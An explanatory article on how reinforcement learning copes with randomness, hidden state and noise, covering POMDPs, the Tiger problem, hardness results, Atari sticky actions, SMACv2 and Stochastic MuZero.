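# Deep neural networks under randomness, hidden information and noise

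## What do non-determinism, partial observability and noise mean?

Deep neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules that people wrote. Their most famous victories came in games that involve no chance and in which both players can see the whole board. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away. Card games, driving and robot control are less predictable, because cards lie face down and wheels slip on wet floors. People call all of this "uncertainty" or "noise", but it includes several separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

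### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe Go, poker and driving in the same basic way. An agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number that measures success. In Go, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent knows into an action, or into a probability for each action. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

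The simplest formal version is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four ingredients:

- a set of states S, where a state is everything about the environment that bears on what happens next;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
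- rewards R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. In a deterministic environment, the transition function T assigns probability 1 to a single next state. In a non-deterministic one, it spreads the probability over several. The agent in an MDP always knows its current state, even when it can't be sure which state an action will lead to.

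The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onward under a given policy π:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability, so randomness enters the value as an average. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The equation is recursive because each state's value depends on the values of its successors, but with finitely many states it is a set of linear equations with one solution.

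*Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (2019) uses a common trick to fit a two-player game into a single-agent model. It skips the positions where the opponent is to move and treats the opponent's moves as part of the environment's transitions. This works cleanly as long as the opponent's way of playing stays fixed, but the transition function T changes once the opponent adapts.

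### Networks, self-play and hand-written programs

A deep network is a long mathematical formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the contents of each square on a board, pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to move the output closer to a target. In supervised learning, people supply the target, such as the label "cat" for a photograph. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. The policy acts, and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely. In self-play, the policy plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does, but its environment also keeps changing.

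In a hand-written program, people write the decision rules, which can be as simple as "brake when the gap ahead falls below two seconds" or far more elaborate. Plaat describes the classic design for board games, which Alan Turing proposed in a 1952 paper and Deep Blue used to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores each position. In the hand-written version, people decide what earns a good score. AlphaGo kept a form of look-ahead search but learned how to judge positions, so the line between trained and hand-written systems is less sharp than the names suggest.

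### When the agent cannot see the state

Kaelbling and colleagues open their paper with a robot in a large office building. The robot has a correct map, but the hallways look much alike from the inside. An observation, which is what the agent receives at one moment, can therefore contain less information than the state. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps the four ingredients of the MDP and adds a set of possible observations and the observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The environment still has a definite state, but the agent does not receive it.

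*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three single-agent versions of Battleship, the board game where players fire at ships they cannot see. The versions have the same rules and state and differ only in what the agent observes. In the first, each observation reports only whether the last shot hit, so the agent must remember where it fired and whether each shot hit. In the second, the observation is a grid of all past hits and misses. The third also shows the ships. An agent with perfect memory could reconstruct the second version's grid from the first version's observations, but not the third version's view of the ships.

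A policy that uses only the current observation does badly here. In the office building, it would take the same action in all places that look alike, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Choosing actions with some randomness helps a little, because it stops the robot from circling forever, but the robot needs memory to act really well.

The tidiest form of memory is a belief: a probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Suppose the current belief gives state s the probability b(s), the agent takes action a, and observation o arrives. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each state s′:

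b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum covers every state s that the agent might have been in, and gives the probability of each state it might be in after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which this observation was likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation just makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues run the belief update on a corridor of four squares. The third square from the left is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way; a move into the end wall leaves the agent where it is. At the start the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares. After it moves east and does not find the goal, its belief is 0.10 for the first square, 0.45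 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another move east, still without the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736, so the agent knows roughly where it is, even though each observation alone gave it almost no information.

If the agent computes its belief correctly, knowing more about its past actions and observations would not improve its choices. A POMDP is therefore an MDP with beliefs in place of states, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs even when there are only two states.

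### The Tiger problem

In the standard small example, an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The two possible arrangements are the problem's two states, and they are equally likely at the start. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and does not move the tiger. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's door 85% of the time and from the other door 15% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

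Opening a door at once is worth (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 on average, so the agent should listen. Say it hears a growl on the left. The tiger has not moved, so the prediction step changes nothing and the update is short:

b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

The right-hand door is now probably safe. Opening it is nevertheless a bad bet, worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl on the left gives

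b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

and opening the right-hand door is now worth about +6.7. Had the second growl come from the right, the two would have cancelled and the belief would have gone back to 0.5.

An agent that acted on the most probable state would open a door after one growl and lose heavily over time. It must also weigh how probable that state is against how much it would lose by being wrong. If the agent has only one action left, it should open a door only when its belief in one side is above 0.90. Below that, listening is better, despite its penalty of 1. With two actions left, the best policy never opens a door straight away, since that would reset the problem and leave the agent with no information for its last action. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, with no limit on the number of actions, the best policy is to listen until one side has had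 two more growls than the other, then open the opposite door.

With that rule, the agent listens about 2.7 times on average before opening a door and opens the tiger's door about 3% of the time, for a net gain of roughly 4 a round. An agent that could see the tiger would gain 10. An agent with no memory could do no better than listen forever, because a single growl never justifies opening a door.

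In the model, listening is an action like any other. It carries a penalty and changes the agent's belief, and the agent chooses it when the information is worth more than the penalty. The agent needs more information when its hearing is less accurate. At 65% accuracy, the optimal rule is to listen until one door leads by five growls. Opening a door at a lead of four would already have a slightly positive expected reward (about +1.5), but continuing to listen has a higher one.

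Tao and colleagues note that modern networks handle problems of this size easily. The Tiger problem is useful for explaining the ideas but of little use for finding the limits of current systems. Hidden state is still common. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of reinforcement learning environments, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that many recent environments, particularly those with language, memory or tools, break the Markov assumption.

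### Five things that people call noise

The tiger's random relocation is an example of a random transition, which is part of T. Another is when the office robot heads for the next intersection and goes too far. In backgammon, two dice can produce 21 different rolls, according to UMBC lecture slides, and a player can't predict the next one by studying the board. Better sensors or a longer memory wouldn't help, so the player has to choose a move that works well across the likely rolls.

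Hidden state differs from randomness because the missing fact already exists. The tiger is already behind one of the doors, and the opponent's cards have already been dealt. Tao and colleagues sort partial observability into eight common forms. For example, a wall may block the view, an enemy may have left the screen, a robot's position on the map may be unknown, an observation may give positions without speeds, or an opponent's way of playing may be unknown. Memory and actions that gather information help with many of these.

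A noisy measurement concerns the right thing but is sometimes wrong, as when the growl is heard from the wrong side or the office robot mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. The formal model also describes noise through O, and Tao and colleagues include it among their eight forms. It deserves a separate name because repeating the measurement helps, at least when the errors are independent. Ten readings from a shaky thermometer give a better estimate than one, but looking at the back of a playing card ten times reveals no more than looking once. Noise may also be the mildest of these problems. In a noisy version of Cartpole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, agents without any memory already do well.

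Wrong training labels cause errors earlier, while the network is being trained. If someone labels a photograph of a wolf as a husky, training pushes the network towards repeating that mistake. T and O don't represent label errors, because both describe the world in which the trained policy acts. The network can therefore carry errors from its training data even when that world is fully observable and deterministic.

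An opponent can also choose the disturbance. Random noise in a photograph makes some pixels lighter and others darker, and the effects on a network's output partly cancel. An attacker who knows the network can change each pixel by just as little, but always in the direction that pushes the output towards a wrong answer. Average performance is the natural measure for random noise, but it can be badly misleading against an attacker, who looks for the worst case. A result on random noise therefore does not apply to worst-case perturbations of the same size.

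### Where the familiar games belong

A deterministic world can look random to an agent that sees only part of it, as Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of a widely used AI textbook, explains in general terms. One example is Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces and a player who tries an illegal move simply tries again. The rules involve no chance, yet the same move, with the player's own pieces on the same squares, can succeed in one game and fail in another because an unseen piece blocks the way. A simpler example is a bat-and-ball video game. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the ball's next position looks random. A few consecutive frames show the direction and remove the uncertainty. The practical difference is that more information can remove apparent randomness but not real randomness. Past rolls of a fair die,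 for example, don't help predict the next one.

*Available games*, the catalogue of the OpenSpiel software library for games research, labels each game by whether it has chance and whether it hides information. Hasegawa-Johnson's *Games of Chance and Imperfect Information* (2020) classifies a handful of games in the same way. The classifications of Go, backgammon and poker below come from these two sources. Stratego, where each player sees the positions of the enemy pieces but not their ranks, belongs in the same group as Battleship and Kriegspiel.

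| Domain | Chance | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Go | None | None |
| Backgammon | Dice | None |
| Stratego | None | Ranks of the opponent's pieces |
| Poker | The deal | The opponent's cards |
| Driving | Slippery roads, sudden events | Blocked views, other drivers' intentions |

Even in Go, a player cannot predict the opponent's reply. Lecture slides from the National University of Singapore call an environment "strategic" if it is deterministic except for the actions of other agents. In Stratego, the opponent's choices also create the hidden information. A poker player can start from the known odds of the deal, but a Stratego player has to start by guessing how people set up their pieces. This is one reason good Stratego play involves equilibrium and deliberate randomness.

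The labels depend on what one counts as the observation. OpenSpiel can therefore list Atari video games as games of perfect information without contradicting Tao and colleagues, who treat a single Atari frame as a partial observation. NUS's *Environment types* (2004) classifies taxi driving as neither fully observable nor deterministic, which is surely right, but what counts as hidden information and what counts as chance is partly the modeller's choice. When a child runs out from behind a parked van, the event looks like chance to the driver, but someone at an upstairs window could see the child coming.

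## Why might success at Go and chess not carry over?

Go has neither chance nor hidden information, and soon after DeepMind's victories several researchers argued that this made it a poor guide to other problems. In October 2017 the company published AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from the rules and self-play and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same approach to surpass the best chess and shogi programs. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that the ideas would generalise easily, because "games are a very, very unusual thing."

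### What makes Go convenient

The 2018 essay *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* gives the fullest list of properties that make Go easy to learn. Only two of the nine concern chance or hidden information. The essay puts Go in the simplest category of AI problems and attributes all of the game's difficulty to the number of moves available at each turn.

| Property | In Go | What it concerns |
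|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A move always has the same result | Chance |
| Fully observable | Both players see every stone | Hidden information |
| Fully known | The program has the complete rules | Perfect simulator |
| Cheap and easy to simulate | A computer can play millions of games | Perfect simulator |
| Easy to score | The rules decide who has won | Clear goal |
| Discrete | Stones go on a fixed set of points | Form of the problem |
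| Static | The board waits while a player thinks | Time pressure |
| Episodic | Each game starts afresh | Form of the problem |
| Single-agent | In self-play, one program plays both sides | Other agents |

"Single-agent" is an odd label for a game with an opponent, and "episodic" fits only in the sense that games end, since moves within a game affect each other. The rest of the list fits well.

The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed stressed different obstacles. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who worked on poker, said that "Most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information" and that most of the field had neglected it. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, pointed to the limits of simulation. A simulation can teach an arm basic physics, but it misses the details of how surfaces touch, so the arm has to practice screwing on a bottle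 cap with a real bottle. Domingos was concerned with goals. A chess program only has to win, but someone has to decide how a self-driving car should weigh arriving promptly against obeying the law and protecting human life.

These objections can be considered separately. A computer can simulate a fair die perfectly even though it can't predict the roll, and it can deal cards and keep them hidden. Backgammon therefore adds chance, and poker adds both chance and hidden information, while keeping Go's known rules, fast simulation and clear score. Driving lacks nearly all of Go's advantages. If a network drives badly, the cause could be a poor simulator or a vague goal, so the failure is weak evidence about the effects of chance or hidden information. Games make those effects easier to isolate, and backgammon had already provided a counterexample to the objection about chance when Gerald Tesauro's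 program reached expert level through self-play in the 1990s.

A commentary in Communications of the ACM suggested that AlphaGo's method might fail at other board games, even those without chance or hidden information, because Monte Carlo tree search had long worked unusually well in Go. In its original form, this search judges a position by playing random games from it. AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi remove much of that doubt.

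The 2018 essay addressed predictions of human-level AI, but it was fairly optimistic about the narrower question of whether deep learning and self-play could go far beyond Go. Its answer was "Probably, yes", because they are more general than hand-written rules. Its example of a game still far out of reach was Dota 2, and Quanta's was StarCraft II, where players see only the areas around their own soldiers and buildings. Such examples soon became outdated. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) already lists StarCraft and poker among the partially observable problems where reinforcement learning had succeeded.

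### Where the method could break

Given a position, AlphaZero's network outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. Look-ahead search uses both to choose a move, and the results of self-play games train the network. Chance and hidden information could interfere at several points in this process, and experiments can test each one.

Search depends on knowing what a move leads to. AlphaZero constructs each future board exactly, and Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, contrasts this with a robot crossing an unfamiliar university building. The robot cannot work out its future positions because it has no information about what lies behind the doors. Many robots treat unseen space as empty, but when Stein's simulated robot planned this way, it kept entering offices that were dead ends. He and his colleagues then had it search over larger actions, such as "explore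 beyond this doorway", each with two possible outcomes: the robot reaches the goal, or it has to come back and choose another doorway. A trained model estimated the probability of success, and the search picked the action with the best expected result. The robot arrived much sooner. Search can therefore work without a certain next state if it has a manageable list of outcomes and reasonably accurate probabilities for them. People had designed Stein's list for navigation, and he concedes that it would be useless for washing dishes.

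AlphaZero also relies on each position having its own value. In Go, the board in principle contains everything needed to judge the position. In the Tiger problem, by contrast, opening the right-hand door loses on average after one growl from the left but gains on average after two in a row. The latest observation is the same in both cases, so a network that estimated value from that observation alone would have to average the two. Estimating value from the belief about where the tiger is solves this problem. Against an opponent, using beliefs may not be enough, because the value of a poker hand also depends on what the opponent believes and on how each player would have bet with other cards.

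Dice also make the training signal noisier. The value network learns from final results, and the same well-played position can lead to a win in one game and a loss in another. Averaging over many games removes this noise slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. Detecting that a position wins 60% of the time rather than 50% takes roughly 100 games, and detecting 51% rather than 50% takes roughly 10,000. Go has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the program randomises some of its own moves during self-play.

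The remaining worry is that hidden information makes memory necessary. The 2018 essay describes AlphaGo Zero as limited to two-player board games on a grid in which nobody needs to remember earlier moves. When the state is hidden, a network also has to learn which past observations to remember.

### Planning with a known model

Theorists study these difficulties in the POMDP model, where they distinguish planning from learning. In planning, the agent already knows the transition, observation and reward probabilities and has to compute a good policy. In learning, it has to discover those probabilities by acting.

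Planning takes little computation when the agent sees the state. In a task with a fixed number of steps (a finite horizon), the planner finds the best action for every state at the last step, then uses the values of those states to do the same for the step before, and so on back to the start. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, put the running time at the order of K⁴ when there are at most K states, K actions and K steps. For each step, state and action, the planner adds up the values of K possible next states. Chance barely matters here because it only adds terms to this sum. With K = 100, the planner does 100 million small operations, which take a laptop about a second. This is polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size.

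When part of the state is hidden, the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. With 10 actions and 10 observations, there are 100 possible histories after one step and 10²⁰ after ten. Researchers call this the curse of history. A planner can replace histories with beliefs, which assign a probability to each possible state, but this leads to the curse of dimensionality. If the planner rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs for two states, 92,378 for ten, and about 43 trillion for a hundred.

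Those problems arise with particular methods, but a 1987 proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis gives strong reason to think that no method avoids them in every case. They proved that finite-horizon planning under partial observability is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it, so a fast method for this kind of planning would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but few computer scientists expect one to exist.

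*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reviews later results. Getting within a fixed margin of the best value is also PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Under a standard assumption, some optimal policies have no description of polynomial size. A network is a description of a policy, so for those problems no network of reasonable size could represent the optimal policy, however well it was trained. Policies without memory have short descriptions, but finding the best one is NP-hard, like many famous puzzles with no known fast solution, and the best one may be far worse than a policy with memory.

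Without a time limit, the problem is even harder. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is undecidable whether any policy in an infinite-horizon POMDP reaches a given value, which means that no algorithm, however slow, answers correctly in every case. The result matters less in practice because only the exact question is undecidable. If later rewards count for less, a planner can ignore the distant future and still get close to the best value. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after step 200 makes up less than 0.004% of the largest possible total.

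### The combination lock

Hidden state can also make learning hard in the worst case. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) constructs a family of POMDPs that behave like combination locks. The agent starts in a good state, and at each step the correct action leads to the next good state. Any other action leads to a bad state, and the agent can never get back to a good one. The good and bad states at a given step look identical, and the agent receives a reward only at the end. Every transition is deterministic, so the path is hard to find only because the state is hidden.

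If a light shows whether each digit is right, an agent can open a lock with 6 steps and 10 actions per step in at most 60 tries, 10 for each digit. Without the light, it can only test whole combinations. There are 10⁶ of them, so an agent that never repeats one needs about 500,000 tries on average and a million at most. Adding two steps raises the maximum from 60 to 80 with the light, and from a million to 100 million without it.

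The light helps only an agent that explores systematically. An agent that entered random digits every time would have a one-in-a-million chance per try, even with the light. DeepMind's Atari player, which had unimpressive results on about a quarter of the games, may have had a milder form of this weakness, according to the commentary in Communications of the ACM. It explored by occasionally taking random actions, and such an agent rarely finds a long sequence that has to be exactly right.

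In the version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues analyse, even the final reward is noisy. The correct combination is rewarded with probability 1/2 + ε and every other combination with probability 1/2, so a single reward is almost no evidence that a combination is correct. For K actions and H steps, the number of tries that any learner needs grows in proportion to K^H/ε², where the factor K^H comes from hidden progress and 1/ε² from noise. With 10 actions and 6 steps, their proof gives a minimum of about 1.4 million tries for ε = 0.1 and 139 million for ε = 0.01. If the correct combination is drawn at random, every learning algorithm limited to fewer tries fails at least a third of the time.

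The lock is hard only because the agent has to discover the combination without seeing the lock's true state. An agent that knew how the lock worked could easily plan for it, because its own actions would determine which state it was in. The finished policy doesn't need memory either. A list of six digits is enough, because the observation shows which step the agent has reached. A programmer who trains the agent in a simulator can avoid the difficulty by adding the light, since the simulator contains the true state. This is possible for card games and video games, but often not for a robot in a real building.

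### When observations are informative enough

Observations in the lock contain no information about progress. Liu and colleagues call such cases pathological and ask what becomes possible without them. Their "weakly revealing" condition uses a table of observation probabilities, with a column for each state and a row for each observation. Multiplying this table by a belief gives the probabilities of the next observation. The condition requires the table's smallest singular value to be at least some α > 0. This value measures how far the table can shrink the difference between two beliefs. If it is zero, two different beliefs can predict the same observations, and no amount of single-step data can tell them apart.

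In a version of the Tiger problem where the agent hears a growl at every step, α depends on how accurately it hears. At 85% accuracy, if two beliefs about the tiger's position differ by some amount, their predictions of the next growl differ by 0.7 times that amount, so α is 0.7. At 65% accuracy α is 0.3, and at 50% it is zero because the growls carry no information.

Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can take exponential time when the only guarantee is that any two states look different. Even with that guarantee, a mixture of two states can look the same as a third. Suppose a building has one room with a red lamp, one with a blue lamp, and a third whose lamp is red half the time and blue otherwise. A robot that is certainly in the third room will see red with the same probability as a robot that is equally likely to be in either of the others.

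For weakly revealing problems, Liu and colleagues give a learning algorithm called OMLE that needs only a polynomial number of tries. It keeps every model of the environment that explains the data almost as well as the best one. It then picks the one that predicts the highest reward, follows that model's best policy for one round, and adds the result to its data. Either the agent does as well as predicted, or the new observations tend to count against that model. The number of tries grows with 1/α and with the size of the problem, and Liu and colleagues prove that some such growth is unavoidable.

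They also study problems with more states than observations, where a single observation can't distinguish all the states but m consecutive steps can. The number of samples needed then includes a factor that grows exponentially with m, which is also unavoidable in general. The extreme case is a lock that reveals nothing until the end, where m is the length of the whole task. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) extends both versions of the condition to games with several players.

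OMLE saves tries but does nothing for computing time. A direct implementation would go through a fine grid of all possible models and solve the planning problem for each, which takes exponential time. Golowich and colleagues attack the planning half under a very similar condition. They call a problem γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

Here O is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. The condition places no limits on the transitions, which can be arbitrarily random.

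Their proof compares two copies of the belief update that start with different beliefs and receive the same actions and observations. In an observable problem, the expected gap between them shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, so events far in the past stop mattering and a policy that uses only a recent window of history comes close to the best. The window needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of states and steps. This gives a quasi-polynomial running time, with an exponent that grows slowly as the problem does. For a problem of size 100, a quasi-polynomial 100 raised to the power log₂ 100 is about 2 × 10¹³, whereas an exponential 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. The guarantee gets worse quickly with poor sensors because the exponent contains 1/γ⁴, which increases 16-fold when γ is halved. They also show that no polynomial-time planner exists for all observable problems, assuming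 that certain logic puzzles need exponential time.

Dobson and colleagues weaken the requirement further. They call a problem ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. In the four-square corridor from the previous section, the three ordinary squares look identical, so γ is zero and the earlier theorem doesn't apply. But a robot that guesses among the three at random is right a third of the time, and it always recognises the goal, so ρ is 1/3.

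A correct guess of the state is as useful as seeing it, because it makes everything earlier irrelevant. In the corridor, the chance that at least one of 12 guesses in a row is correct exceeds 99%. The planner cannot identify which guess was correct, so it stores a short recent history and a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. This is compact enough for quasi-polynomial planning. Every observable problem is also decodable, and decodability is easier to check because computing the best ρ takes polynomial time, while computing the best γ is NP-hard. The running time still has 1/ρ in its exponent, so the guarantee is much weaker in a building with a hundred identical hallways, where ρ is at most 1/100, than in the corridor.

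### From theorems to trained networks

The hardness proofs concern the worst problems in a class, which may be very unlike the tasks people care about. Golowich and colleagues examined the simpler of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's constructions and found that its agent receives no observations about the hidden state, whereas a poker player sees the bets and a driver sees most of the road. But the positive theorems guarantee little for either task, because their running times and numbers of tries depend on the number of states, and tasks with camera images or long games have far too many states to list.

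Exact planning is also infeasible in Go, even though players can see the whole board. The K⁴ method is fast relative to the number of states, but Quanta Magazine notes that Go has many more configurations than the universe has atoms. AlphaGo won anyway, by generalising from positions it had seen to similar ones it had not. Neither the K⁴ result nor PSPACE-completeness measures how well a network can generalise, so the difference in complexity class does not explain the success at Go or predict failure at poker.

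Networks are also trained with different algorithms from the ones that have guarantees. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to increase reward. At best, as Golowich and colleagues point out, such methods settle on a policy that small changes cannot improve, and a much better one may exist. The theorems give no estimate of the gap between these two policies for any particular game or robot. Most of the theorems also assume a single agent in an environment with fixed probabilities, whereas in self-play the opponent keeps changing.

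## What goes wrong when the environment is random?

Several well-known methods fail when transitions are random, mostly because researchers developed and tested them in environments where the same action in a given state always had the same result. In theory, randomness should be among the easier problems, because when an agent sees the state and knows the probabilities, chance only adds terms to the sum that gives an action's expected value.

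### Memorised action sequences

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on its games, was originally deterministic too. Each game always started in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produced the same score. An agent could therefore do well by finding one good sequence and replaying it without looking at the screen. Researchers call a policy that ignores its observations "open-loop" and one that uses them "closed-loop".

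*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses an algorithm called the Brute to show how far memorising can go. The Brute stores everything it has done and seen as a tree of histories, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. It doesn't generalise at all, so identical screens reached through different histories are separate entries in the tree. But in a deterministic game, it needs to try an action only once after a given history to know the result.

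To test whether an agent depends on this, Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions". At every time step there is a 25% chance that the environment repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They ran the Brute and DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing network, with and without this change. These are the average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
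|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier experiment with different evaluation rules, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, its scores collapsed. If a memorised sequence switches action 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After one late switch, the Brute is in a history it has probably never encountered, whereas DQN can continue because it chooses its actions based on what is on the screen.

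The result shows that DQN had not merely memorised sequences. It is weaker evidence of how DQN would handle heavier randomness, because an agent can cope with sticky actions just by reacting to what happened.

The kind of randomness also matters. Some researchers had started each game with a random number of do-nothing moves, but the rest of the game was still deterministic, and methods like the Brute continued to do well. Others occasionally replaced the agent's action with a random one. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single random action can make a competent player fall off. Sticky actions are less disruptive because the player can stop pressing before reaching the edge. The chance that the old action is still repeating four time steps later is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%.

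Training with randomness can lower a player's scores in deterministic games. Machado and colleagues reproduce a 2015 comparison by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone of two versions of an Atari player. The version trained with random disturbances scored lower in the deterministic games than the version that had memorised them, but it held up better once the games became random.

A similar weakness turned up in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a set of 14 small battles against the game's built-in computer opponent. A separate agent controls each soldier and sees only a limited distance. By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) retrained two of them, giving each agent only its own ID number and the time step. In several battles these agents still did as well as agents with normal observations, and at least one of the two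 algorithms found a good policy in 10 of the 14. Each battle always started with the same types of soldiers in the same positions, so a fixed sequence of actions was often enough.

This also undermined SMAC as a test of hidden information. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, some fixed list of actions is optimal, as in the combination lock. The finished policy can follow that list without observations, so hiding information from the agents doesn't lower the best achievable result.

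Ellis and colleagues' replacement benchmark, SMACv2, draws the soldiers' types and starting positions at random for every battle. The open-loop policy failed to learn on any map. Ordinary algorithms won roughly half their battles when the armies were the same size and very few when 20 soldiers faced 23.

Hiding information also began to matter once the environment was random. In a harder version of SMACv2, only the first soldier to spot an enemy can see it. The algorithms struggled to reach even modest win rates with six soldiers against five, although they came close to solving some of the same battles when every soldier could see every enemy within range. Giving each of the other soldiers a 50% chance of seeing the enemy hardly helped.

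### Planning for a single future

AlphaZero looks ahead using the game's exact rules, while DeepMind's later program MuZero learns its own model of the game. One part of its network turns the current observation into an internal state, another predicts the internal state that follows an action, and a third estimates values and suggests promising actions. The model predicts exactly one next state for each action, which is correct in Go but wrong in 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid and a new tile appears in a random empty square after every move.

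Suppose a player can either take 6 points or roll a die, look at the result, and bet on "high" or "low". A correct bet earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. Rolling is worth 10 points because the player sees the result before betting. A planner that blends all possible rolls into one average future has no result to base the bet on, so it values rolling at 5 points and takes the 6. A planner that assumed one particular roll would get this decision right, but in other games it would choose actions that work only if the outcome it assumed happens.

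Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* that the problem can appear even in chess. They treated the opponent as part of the environment, so each of the agent's moves could lead to many positions. MuZero, which makes only a single prediction for each move, performed badly. The researchers' method did much better by searching over both the agent's actions and discrete codes for the environment's possible responses.

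Stochastic MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2022, uses the same idea. Schrittwieser (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, explains that it splits every transition into a part that the agent controls and a part that it doesn't. The search works as follows:

1. The network turns the current observation into an internal state, which is the root of the search tree.
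2. For each action that the search tries, the network predicts an "afterstate", the situation after the action but before chance has had its effect. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls.
3. From the afterstate, the network predicts a value and the probability of each chance outcome.
4. The search draws one outcome according to these probabilities, and the network predicts the next state from the afterstate and the outcome.
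5. The network estimates the value of that state and suggests actions, and the search uses the estimate to update everything above it in the tree.

The tree therefore alternates between decision nodes, where the search favours actions that look good or that it has rarely tried, and chance nodes, where it samples. After many passes, the value of an afterstate approaches the average over outcomes c, each weighted by its probability:

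Q(afterstate) ≈ Σ Pr(c | afterstate) V(next state after c)

In the dice example, the search would visit high and low rolls separately, find the right bet for each, and value rolling at 10.

The network isn't told what the possible chance outcomes are. During training, an additional network called an encoder takes in what actually happened next and assigns it one of a fixed number of codes. The main network learns to predict how likely each code is from the afterstate alone, because the future isn't available during play. In backgammon, the trained model used 21 codes, which is the number of different rolls of two dice. In Go, which involves no chance, it assigned all the probability to one code.

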